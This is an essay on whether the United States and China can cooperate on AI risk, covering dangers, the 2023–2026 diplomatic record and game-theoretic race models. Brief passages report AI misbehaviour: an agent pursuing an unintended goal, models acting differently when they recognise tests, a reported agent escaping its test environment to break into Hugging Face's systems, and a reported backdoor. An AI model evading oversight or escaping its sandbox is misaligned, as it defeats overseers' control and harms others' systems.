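# International Cooperation on AI and the Case For and Against a Single Dominant State

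## States, AI developers and the risks at issue

International cooperation on artificial intelligence is the attempt by governments to coordinate how states and companies develop and use the most capable AI systems, to reduce dangers that no country can contain alone. The United States and China lead the field and are also military and economic rivals. Scholars and officials disagree about how much such rivals can coordinate, and some doubt that agreement among rivals is the best route to safety.

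Can rival states coordinate on AI risk, and would dominance by one state make good outcomes more or less likely? The answers depend on each other. Someone who expects little from treaties between rivals has a reason to favor a single state strong enough to impose rules on the rest. Fear of what that state would do is a reason to settle for imperfect treaties instead.

### The technology in late 2026

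*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the nearer milestone. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They think superintelligence may follow AGI quickly, because AI that is good at AI research can help build a successor that is even better at it. They also cite sceptics who point out that brilliant ideas still have to pass through procurement and production before they change much.

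*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train a modern model on data and feedback rather than writing its goals line by line, and then test how it behaves. The training can go wrong without anyone noticing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent was *misaligned*, meaning that it pursued something other than what people intended.

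*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. *Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, supplied mainly by advanced chips in data centres. Chips matter to diplomacy because they are physical goods that governments can count and refuse to export. A large share of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already causes tension between the United States and China.

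AI capabilities have advanced quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, mainly measures them by the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability, such as 50 per cent (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that coding agents could reliably finish some tasks of about half an hour. By December the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a looser standard than "reliably", but that does not explain so large a gap. AI also writes most of the code at leading laboratories. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported in 2026 that Anthropic put the share of its code written by AI above 90 per cent and Google put its share at 75 per cent, up from 25 per cent in October 2024. Koray Kavukcuoglu,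 the head of Google DeepMind, said in an interview on 29 November 2026 that AI that helps to build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). People still direct the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that no AI system yet designs and develops its successor fully on its own, though this could happen sooner than most institutions expect.

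### The actors

Private companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the leading models in the United States, and the government treats their success as a national interest. President Donald Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration says it is pursuing "global AI dominance".

China's intentions are harder to read. Rendall and colleagues think that China, at least in public, neither talks nor acts as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who attributes the story of a two-country race almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. But China's government keeps its strategic plans private, so its public silence is weak evidence of its intentions. Rendall and colleagues also accept that China may feel compelled to race if the American story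 is widely believed. They add that the United States has not always acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on exporting advanced chips to China.

Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers keep much of what they know about their models to themselves, so governments and outside researchers often lack the evidence to judge a risk. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), part of a debate on US–Chinese rivalry, Miles Brundage argues that commercial developers already cut corners on safety and security to keep up with each other. A government that signs an agreement on AI is therefore promising how companies will behave, and those companies may have commercial reasons to act otherwise.

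Most other states build no leading models but are affected by those built elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the figure is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Low use does not protect a country from an engineered pathogen or a war between great powers, and preparation is patchy even in countries with policies in place. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), produced by a Chinese-led group with Ó hÉigeartaigh as one of its three co-leads, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

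Smaller states have some room to act. Singapore, for example, has convened researchers from the United States and China. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the result of its May 2026 meeting. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to the meeting, as did staff of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. They all took part as individuals, so the document shows what experts from both countries can agree on but does not commit either government.

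### Four dangers, and which of them cross borders

A state has a direct interest in the work of a rival's laboratories only if the consequences could affect it. The dangers of advanced AI differ a good deal in how far they could affect other states.

**Loss of control.** Bengio and colleagues write that a severe loss of control would require AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity, for example with access to critical infrastructure. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect either that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 per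 cent or more. Newer and more concrete evidence comes from Casper and Mindermann, who describe behaviour that undermines oversight, such as recognising a test and acting differently during it, as a major practical problem for safety testing.

This danger crosses borders easily, because software can copy itself onto computers anywhere. Rendall and colleagues conclude that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence, and it is hard to think of an exception. But this common interest won't persuade officials who regard loss of control as science fiction to give up anything to prevent it, and those who take the danger seriously may still fear the rival more. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that governments could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind.

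**Misuse by small groups.** Advanced AI could give a few people abilities that once required a state. The political scientist James Fearon argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that the main threat to national security from AGI is that individuals and small groups could make biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The evidence on weapons comes largely from tests. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Casper and Mindermann report that AI now outscores PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, though high scores do not show that someone could use the AI to build a working weapon. In computer security, AI is already having effects outside the laboratory. New models have increased the number of vulnerabilities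 that people find in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent.

Pathogens, malicious code and AI models can all spread across borders. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it unsupervised, and the developer cannot recall it. Casper and Mindermann estimate that such open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to twelve months. They call managing this risk a shared international interest, which seems right for pandemics but less clearly right for hacking, since some states are themselves responsible for it. Bengio and colleagues report that groups associated with governments use AI in cyber operations, and a government that benefits from a tool is ambivalent about restricting it.

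AI could make **war between great powers** more likely in several ways. Rendall and colleagues point to automation that leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, possibly including decisions about nuclear weapons. They also point to the difficulty of judging who is ahead, since nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count aircraft or missiles. As a result, two governments might each expect to win. A government might also strike early because it fears its rival is about to pull far ahead.

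Fearon doubts that AI would let anyone safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Defenders can use decoys, cut their systems off from networks and vary their delivery methods, and no attacker could rehearse the operation under real conditions. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues in effect that this may not matter, because leaders act on what they believe about a technology. If both are right, a state might still launch a preventive attack out of a mistaken fear that a rival could use AI to disarm it.

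War between nuclear powers would harm both sides and a great many bystanders, so both sides have an interest in avoiding it. But their interests also conflict. Each side would like to be the one whose military strength the other has to respect, and measures that make war less likely can require one side to give up more than the other.

**Abuse of AI-based power by a government.** A government could use advanced AI to watch, manipulate and coerce people far more thoroughly than human officials can, and perhaps to make its rule permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has cited the prospect of lasting totalitarian rule as a reason for the United States to stay ahead. Rendall and colleagues find the fear reasonable but add that an American monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States. In either case, the first victims would be the government's own citizens,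 on whose behalf it signs treaties. Rulers who hope to gain from such power have no interest in agreeing to a rule against it. Other states have a direct stake once the government turns its power outward, and their worry is then domination by a foreign state.

Experts from rival countries find it easiest to discuss dangers that do not come from a government, and the choice of topics in the World Internet Conference's report fits this pattern. The report groups the risks under five headings, including misuse and crime, failures of critical systems, and catastrophic risks such as loss of control. None of the headings mentions abuse by a government, and the report leaves out military AI while acknowledging that it poses serious risks.

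### Anarchy and the security dilemma

States may fail to prevent something even when they share an interest in preventing it. Scholars of international relations attribute this to *anarchy*, the absence of an authority above states that can enforce agreements. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that a policy of cooperation may benefit every state if all follow it, but be disastrous for a state that follows it alone. Governments know this and hold back, so they can all end up worse off than necessary, even if every one of them is satisfied with the status quo.

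Anarchy also gives rise to the *security dilemma*, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Private individuals can usually protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows. Jervis contrasts this with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain saw it as a threat, and often overlooked how vulnerable German trade and colonies had long been to British ships.

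AI can be misread in the same way. A government that uses a model to find and repair flaws in its own networks can use the same model to find flaws in its rival's. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are so closely integrated, and often so similar in function, that an outsider would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. A rival without that access will tend to assume the worst.

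States sometimes have good reason to fear each other. Jervis grants that the British were half right, since the German navy was indeed an instrument against Britain. The security dilemma explains how states that want only safety can drift into competition and war, a process that Jervis calls the "spiral model" and Charles Glaser discusses in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*. The security dilemma explains much less about a state that wants to dominate. How far the rivalry between the United States and China fits the model therefore depends on what each government wants, and open American talk of dominance makes it harder for Beijing to believe that the United States wants only safety.

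States regularly make and keep agreements under anarchy, the absence of a common ruler. Charles Lipson, in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984), sets out the view that states can establish effective joint controls without a higher power, and quotes the political theorist Brian Barry on the possibility of stable expectations, particularly in economic matters. AI is hard to classify as either an economic or a security matter, because the same chips and models have commercial and military uses.

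## What cooperation on AI means and how far governments have gone

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane described cooperation as governments changing their policies to suit each other better, usually after some bargaining. He contrasted it with *harmony*, in which the policy each government prefers for its own reasons already suits the others. If the United States and China each keep advanced models away from terrorists purely for their own protection, they are in harmony. They cooperate when one does something it otherwise would not, such as sharing intelligence about a terrorist group's use of AI, because the other will do the same.

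When governments' policies already suit one another, leaders can present that harmony as an agreement. A promise to continue an existing policy requires no sacrifice, so it is poor evidence that a government would accept a limit that did require one. The promise can still be useful, because it may reassure a rival that had assumed the worst.

### Seven forms of cooperation

Cooperation on AI can take at least seven forms, listed here roughly in order of how much they ask of a government.

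| Form | What each government has to do | United States and China in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging views | Send officials and be somewhat open about its worries | Official talks in May 2024 and September 2026 |
| Incident warnings | Tell a rival quickly about accidents and attacks, including embarrassing ones | Agreement to set up a channel |
| Shared testing methods | Show how it checks models for dangerous abilities | An American plan to exchange practices |
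| Limits on use | Give up certain uses of AI, such as letting it decide on a nuclear launch | Statements by leaders and officials, but no treaty |
| Limits on development | Keep its companies below some level of capability or compute, or make them meet safety conditions first | No agreement |
| Moratorium | Halt a defined kind of development for a fixed time or until a condition is met | No agreement |
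| Joint project | Build the most advanced AI together with other states and share control of it | No agreement |

The order is only rough. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons is a limit on use, but it requires little of most governments, since nearly all of them have already renounced such weapons by treaty. Sharing test methods can be riskier than it sounds, because a detailed test of a model's hacking ability could also help a rival make its own models better at hacking.

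Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a sequence of steps to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Amodei wanted governments to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as the ban on AI-made biological weapons. They would then build ways to check each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. The United States and China have started with alerts instead. An alert system is easier to set up between two governments than among all of them, and it can start operating before anyone has worked out how to check commitments.

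### Four tests of feasibility

An agreement is feasible only if it meets four conditions. First, every government has to expect to do better with the agreement than without it, even after accounting for the lost chance to get ahead. Second, each government has to be able to verify that the others are complying. Third, the parties have to be able to enforce the agreement themselves, since no authority stands above them. They can do this by making sure that cheaters end up worse off, for example by restricting trade or resuming whatever they had agreed to stop. Finally, leaders have to get the agreement adopted at home, where legislators, generals and companies may oppose it and a successor may drop it.

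How hard these tests are to pass depends on the form of cooperation. An incident channel is hard to verify. If China hears nothing from Washington for six months, it can't tell whether American laboratories had no accidents or the White House hid one. But China loses little by staying in the channel, because it is no worse off than it was without one. A limit on development is much riskier, since a state that complies while its rival cheats could fall permanently behind. Success with the early steps is therefore weak evidence that the later ones are feasible.

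A pledge that a government would keep anyway hardly needs verification or enforcement. Much of what governments have agreed on AI so far consists of such pledges.

### 2023 and 2024: declarations and one round of talks

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The declaration warned that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Its signatories promised more research and more meetings, but it set no limits on anyone. Even that level of agreement did not last. At the Paris summit of February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain declined to.

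Britain and the United States also founded AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models. In November 2024 a group of governments linked such bodies in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the network's mission as sharing research on AI risks and building good practice for testing. The network is an example of the third form of cooperation, but its founding members were countries that mostly trusted each other already, and they did not include China.

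American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for talks focused on military uses of AI. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. No second round followed for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao, the deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls that gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

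A firmer statement came on 16 November 2024, when President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and both said that people, not AI, must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement leaves out the early-warning and intelligence systems that would inform that decision. It was also not a formal agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's, and that the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it. In Keohane's terms, this is closer to harmony than to cooperation. The statement still has some value, because each government now knows that the other is willing to say this in public, and a later leader who wanted to automate a launch decision would have to break with a known position.

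### May 2026: an agreement to talk

According to MacCarthy and Schonander, a new model led the two governments to resume talks. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release the model to the public. It let selected organisations use Mythos to repair their own systems, and their number grew to 150 in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. This gave Beijing concrete reason to worry about what American laboratories were building, and Washington concrete reason to worry about who else might soon have a similar model.

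Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. Afterwards Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep advanced models out of the hands of non-state actors. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. Bessent named a purpose that suits both governments, since neither wants terrorists or criminals to have such tools, while Guo named only a format. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found the same pattern in the summit as a whole, with Washington publicizing deals and Beijing publicizing a doctrine, and called it a "mutually useful ambiguity". Four months later nobody had signed anything, and Stan published an article headlined *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

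Specialists disagreed over the summer about how much the United States and China should try to agree on. Chris McGuire, a former official in the Biden administration, wanted agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thought the two governments could set up a way to manage crises and agree on red lines in areas such as cyber operations, biosecurity and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both plans were too ambitious. They wanted technical experts to meet regularly and compare how they assess and reduce specific dangers, without either side trading concessions. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "parallel", meaning that each government acts for its own reasons and tells the other what it has learned.

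Parallel action passes the four tests easily because it requires so little. Its defenders expect it to build the trust that stricter agreements need. The record up to that point gave little support for this expectation, since the Geneva talks had led to two years of silence. MacCarthy and Schonander can fairly answer that Geneva failed because the wrong people took part.

Relations worsened in the meantime. Xiao lists causes including American accusations that Chinese firms had copied capabilities from US models, Bessent's talk of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and a report in a Chinese government database of a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude. Xiao also faults Beijing for never publishing an agenda for the dialogue, which left the Americans to shape it.

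### September 2026: the dialogue and the incident channel

In Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a way to communicate and nothing like a treaty. On 24 September China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), they held it within their existing trade consultations, which explains why the ministry could call it the first despite the Geneva meeting.

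The proposal led to an announcement when Xi made a state visit to Washington that week. The White House published the terms late on 25 September, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the main ones. The governments would create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI", meet again by November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), is closely similar, describing a dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

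The visible difference is the name each side uses for AI. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the term the Trump administration now uses for AI in general and not only for systems far beyond human ability. China's text keeps to "artificial intelligence". CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the American usage. The difference has no practical effect, but the White House reported an agreement where Beijing reported something weaker, and the same thing happened again in November over a more serious matter.

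The channel is the firmest result of the year because both governments confirmed it. It is also needed because, as Xiao describes, an AI error or an unintended cyber action could look like a deliberate attack, and a government with little time or trust might retaliate before it learned the truth. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit also produced an agreement to speed up work on crisis communication between the two militaries, but otherwise reported no major breakthroughs.

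### November 2026: Shenzhen and military decisions

Bessent outlined Washington's aims for the dialogue in New York on 10 November, telling an audience that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange would move the two countries to the third form of cooperation, shared testing methods. Bessent said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

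It is unclear whether officials held the session both governments had promised for November. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither China's account of that meeting nor Bessent's remarks after it mentioned a separate session or an exchange of testing practices. The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the next round, in which case the most technical part of the plan has yet to begin.

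Three accounts of the meeting differ over what the leaders agreed.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought at least minimum guardrails on AI would be good, and that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation that held the technology back, so the minimum could be very low.

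Bessent gave CNBC a more specific version on 20 November, which Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Bessent also said that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and later in the interview described the agreement as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first statement covers any military decision, but the other two cover only major operations and would allow an armed drone to choose its own target in a small engagement. None of the statements defines "involved", which could describe a commander who weighs the evidence or an operator who approves a list of targets in a few seconds.

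The official Chinese account does not include the agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication on the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". His statement does not mention the military, and he had used almost the same words at a conference in Shanghai in July and at the White House in September.

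Bessent may still be right despite the omission, since official summaries leave things out and a rule about human involvement fits both Xi's general line and the nuclear statement of 2024. But an understanding that only one party has described is weak, because the other can later deny it or define it as it likes. Both militaries would also give up more under such a rule than under the nuclear statement. No leader is eager to let a machine decide to start a nuclear war, but in conventional fighting a faster, more automated force may well have an advantage. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

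### What the two governments left out

Controls on the export of advanced chips are the largest omission. Beijing has pressed harder on them than on any other AI issue, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that the September talks excluded them. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend this separation, so that a dispute over chips can't end the safety talks. Xiao argues that new restrictions just before a meeting damage the confidence on which technical talks depend. The US Commerce Department did this on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, when it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. The meeting went ahead and Xi still called for closer work on AI safety, so the separation held, at least for talks as undemanding as these. But an American government that won't discuss chips has less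 to offer in return if it ever wants China to accept a limit on development.

The governments did not agree to slow anything down. Hours before Xi arrived at the White House on 24 September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China did too. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Some companies sound more willing to slow down than their government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Security Council that the company had slowed development before and would do so again, according to Roytburg. But one company's decision to slow down does not oblige its competitors, in China or at home, to do the same.

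The channel has no published threshold, and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other. In the summer, for example, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that the safeguards on closed American models prevented his team from using them to respond to the intrusion, so it used an open Chinese model instead. No Chinese system was harmed, so Washington would have had no duty to report the incident under a narrow reading of "national security event", but a broader reading would include it as the kind of early warning Beijing would want.

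The September announcements also name no office that would send or receive a warning. Trade officials led the AI talks, and Xiao describes a gap in both countries between the people who understand the most advanced systems, who mostly work in companies and universities, and the people with authority to act in a crisis. As a first step, Xiao proposes that each government name emergency contact points in the relevant agencies.

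### Global rules and the United Nations

The two governments disagree about where rules for the rest of the world should come from. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and two days later he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). That same week, his Treasury Secretary, Bessent, had proposed the incident channel to China. These positions are compatible if Trump objects to international regulators but not to direct communication between governments. Bessent's insistence that the channel was not a treaty suggests that the administration saw it this way. The episode also suggests that an American president can get a bilateral channel adopted at home more easily than a global rule.

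China wants the United Nations to be the main channel. Guo repeated this on 28 September, when a reporter asked whether the dialogue with Washington was enough to govern AI worldwide. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes him as placing the bilateral talks alongside the UN. China gives up little by preferring the UN, because developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly and many of them share Beijing's dislike of American export controls.

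In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who also leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chaired the panel and spoke to the Security Council in September. He said the aim was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". Neither the panel nor the dialogue can oblige a state to do anything, so for now both count as exchanges of views.

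In July 2026 China also launched its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that China pitched it to the developing world as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. According to Xiao, some in Washington see it as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that measures taken for safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Many governments that build no leading models share that suspicion, and the United States and China would have to overcome it before others joined a safety agreement between them. But the organisation can't coordinate the two countries whose laboratories matter most, because the United States isn't a member.

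### The Miami summit

Trump and Xi are to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). The summit looks unlikely to produce wider rules on AI. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said that the United States had cut back the G20's agenda by July and treated the summit largely as a setting for the two leaders. Tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires in January, will leave them less time for AI. If they do discuss AI again, the most useful next steps would be small: a Chinese statement that confirms or corrects Bessent's account of the military understanding, a list of the incidents that call for a warning, and the names of the people who will answer.

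## When holding back serves a state's own interest

No government has agreed to slow AI development. A common explanation is that if the United States held back, China would press on and win, and Chinese leaders can reason the same way about the United States. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents this position as a prisoner's dilemma before arguing against it. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma matters for diplomacy. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is a state's best choice whatever its rival does, so a believable promise of restraint from the rival would not change that choice. But if a state would rather hold back as long as its rival does too, such a promise may be all it needs.

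### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, presents a simple model that allows for both possibilities. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both also lose c because of the added danger. If they make the same choice, they are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance of coming first falls to x, which is less than one half.

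Suppose, for illustration, that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a cautious country has a 25 per cent chance of coming first against an accelerating rival. If the danger reduces each country's payoff by 1, the average payoffs are as follows, with the country's own first and its rival's second.

| Danger costs 1 | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
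| Accelerate | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each country does better by accelerating, getting 7 rather than 6 if the other holds back and 5 rather than 3 if the other accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 5, although both would have got 6 by holding back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. The next case raises the harm from the danger to 3 and leaves everything else the same.

| Danger costs 3 | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
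|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Accelerate | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A country that expects its rival to hold back now does better by holding back too, because it gets 6 instead of 5. A country that expects its rival to accelerate should still accelerate, because it gets 3 instead of 1. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, or trust game, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. It has two *equilibria*, outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing only its own choice. In one, both countries hold back, and in the other, both accelerate.

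Abraham and colleagues show that the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), a country's average gain from its better chance of coming first if it accelerates alone. In the example, this gain is 0.25 × 8, or 2. A country should hold back if it believes the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than the gain divided by c. The required chance is two-thirds when c is 3 and one-fifth when c is 10. In the prisoner's dilemma it is above 100 per cent, so a country should not hold back however much its rival reassures it.

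*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, expresses the condition as a threshold probability of catastrophe. Suppose that, compared with a world without superintelligence, winning is better by an amount W and catastrophe is worse by an amount D. A state that builds while its rival pauses faces a probability p of catastrophe and otherwise wins, so pausing is better once p exceeds W / (W + D). This threshold is 50 per cent if catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

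The cost of losing to the rival does not appear in this formula, because a state can't lose to a rival that is pausing. Fear of losing therefore can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But the more a state fears losing, the more it must trust its rival to pause too, because a state that pauses alone suffers the loss. One reader of the post raised a different problem, which is that an ageing leader could value winning far more than the country does, because getting superintelligence soon might let them live for a very long time instead of dying.

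Katzke and Futerman (2024) also describe the race as a trust dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, concludes that cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. These results agree because each includes a large common danger in the payoffs. A leader who does not believe in that danger still faces the first game.

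### Rivals, hostility and information

A model with only two speeds leaves out the different degrees of care that real developers can take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, so a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than disaster.

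Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than corner-cutting. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams take no risk, three teams run a 33 per cent risk of disaster, and five run a 60 per cent risk. Each extra rival makes a team less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting corners.

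Less obviously, information can increase the risk of disaster. The two teams that ran no risk when they knew nothing about their capabilities face a 33 per cent risk if each learns its own, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble. If both capabilities become public, the risk is 42 per cent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. Halving the enmity between the teams lowers these figures to 19 and 23 per cent.

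Armstrong and colleagues also found exceptions. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. When each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak team that gambled is then less likely to win.

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the outcome. They call a race *decisive* if a small lead in performance greatly improves a state's chance of winning, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting corners on safety is more likely to change the result. Making capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise openness lowers the risk on balance, because states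 that discover they are far apart in capability compete less.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long a bomb would take, and it spent heavily and pressed ahead in secret. The sequence fits their account, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which could by itself explain the secrecy and haste.

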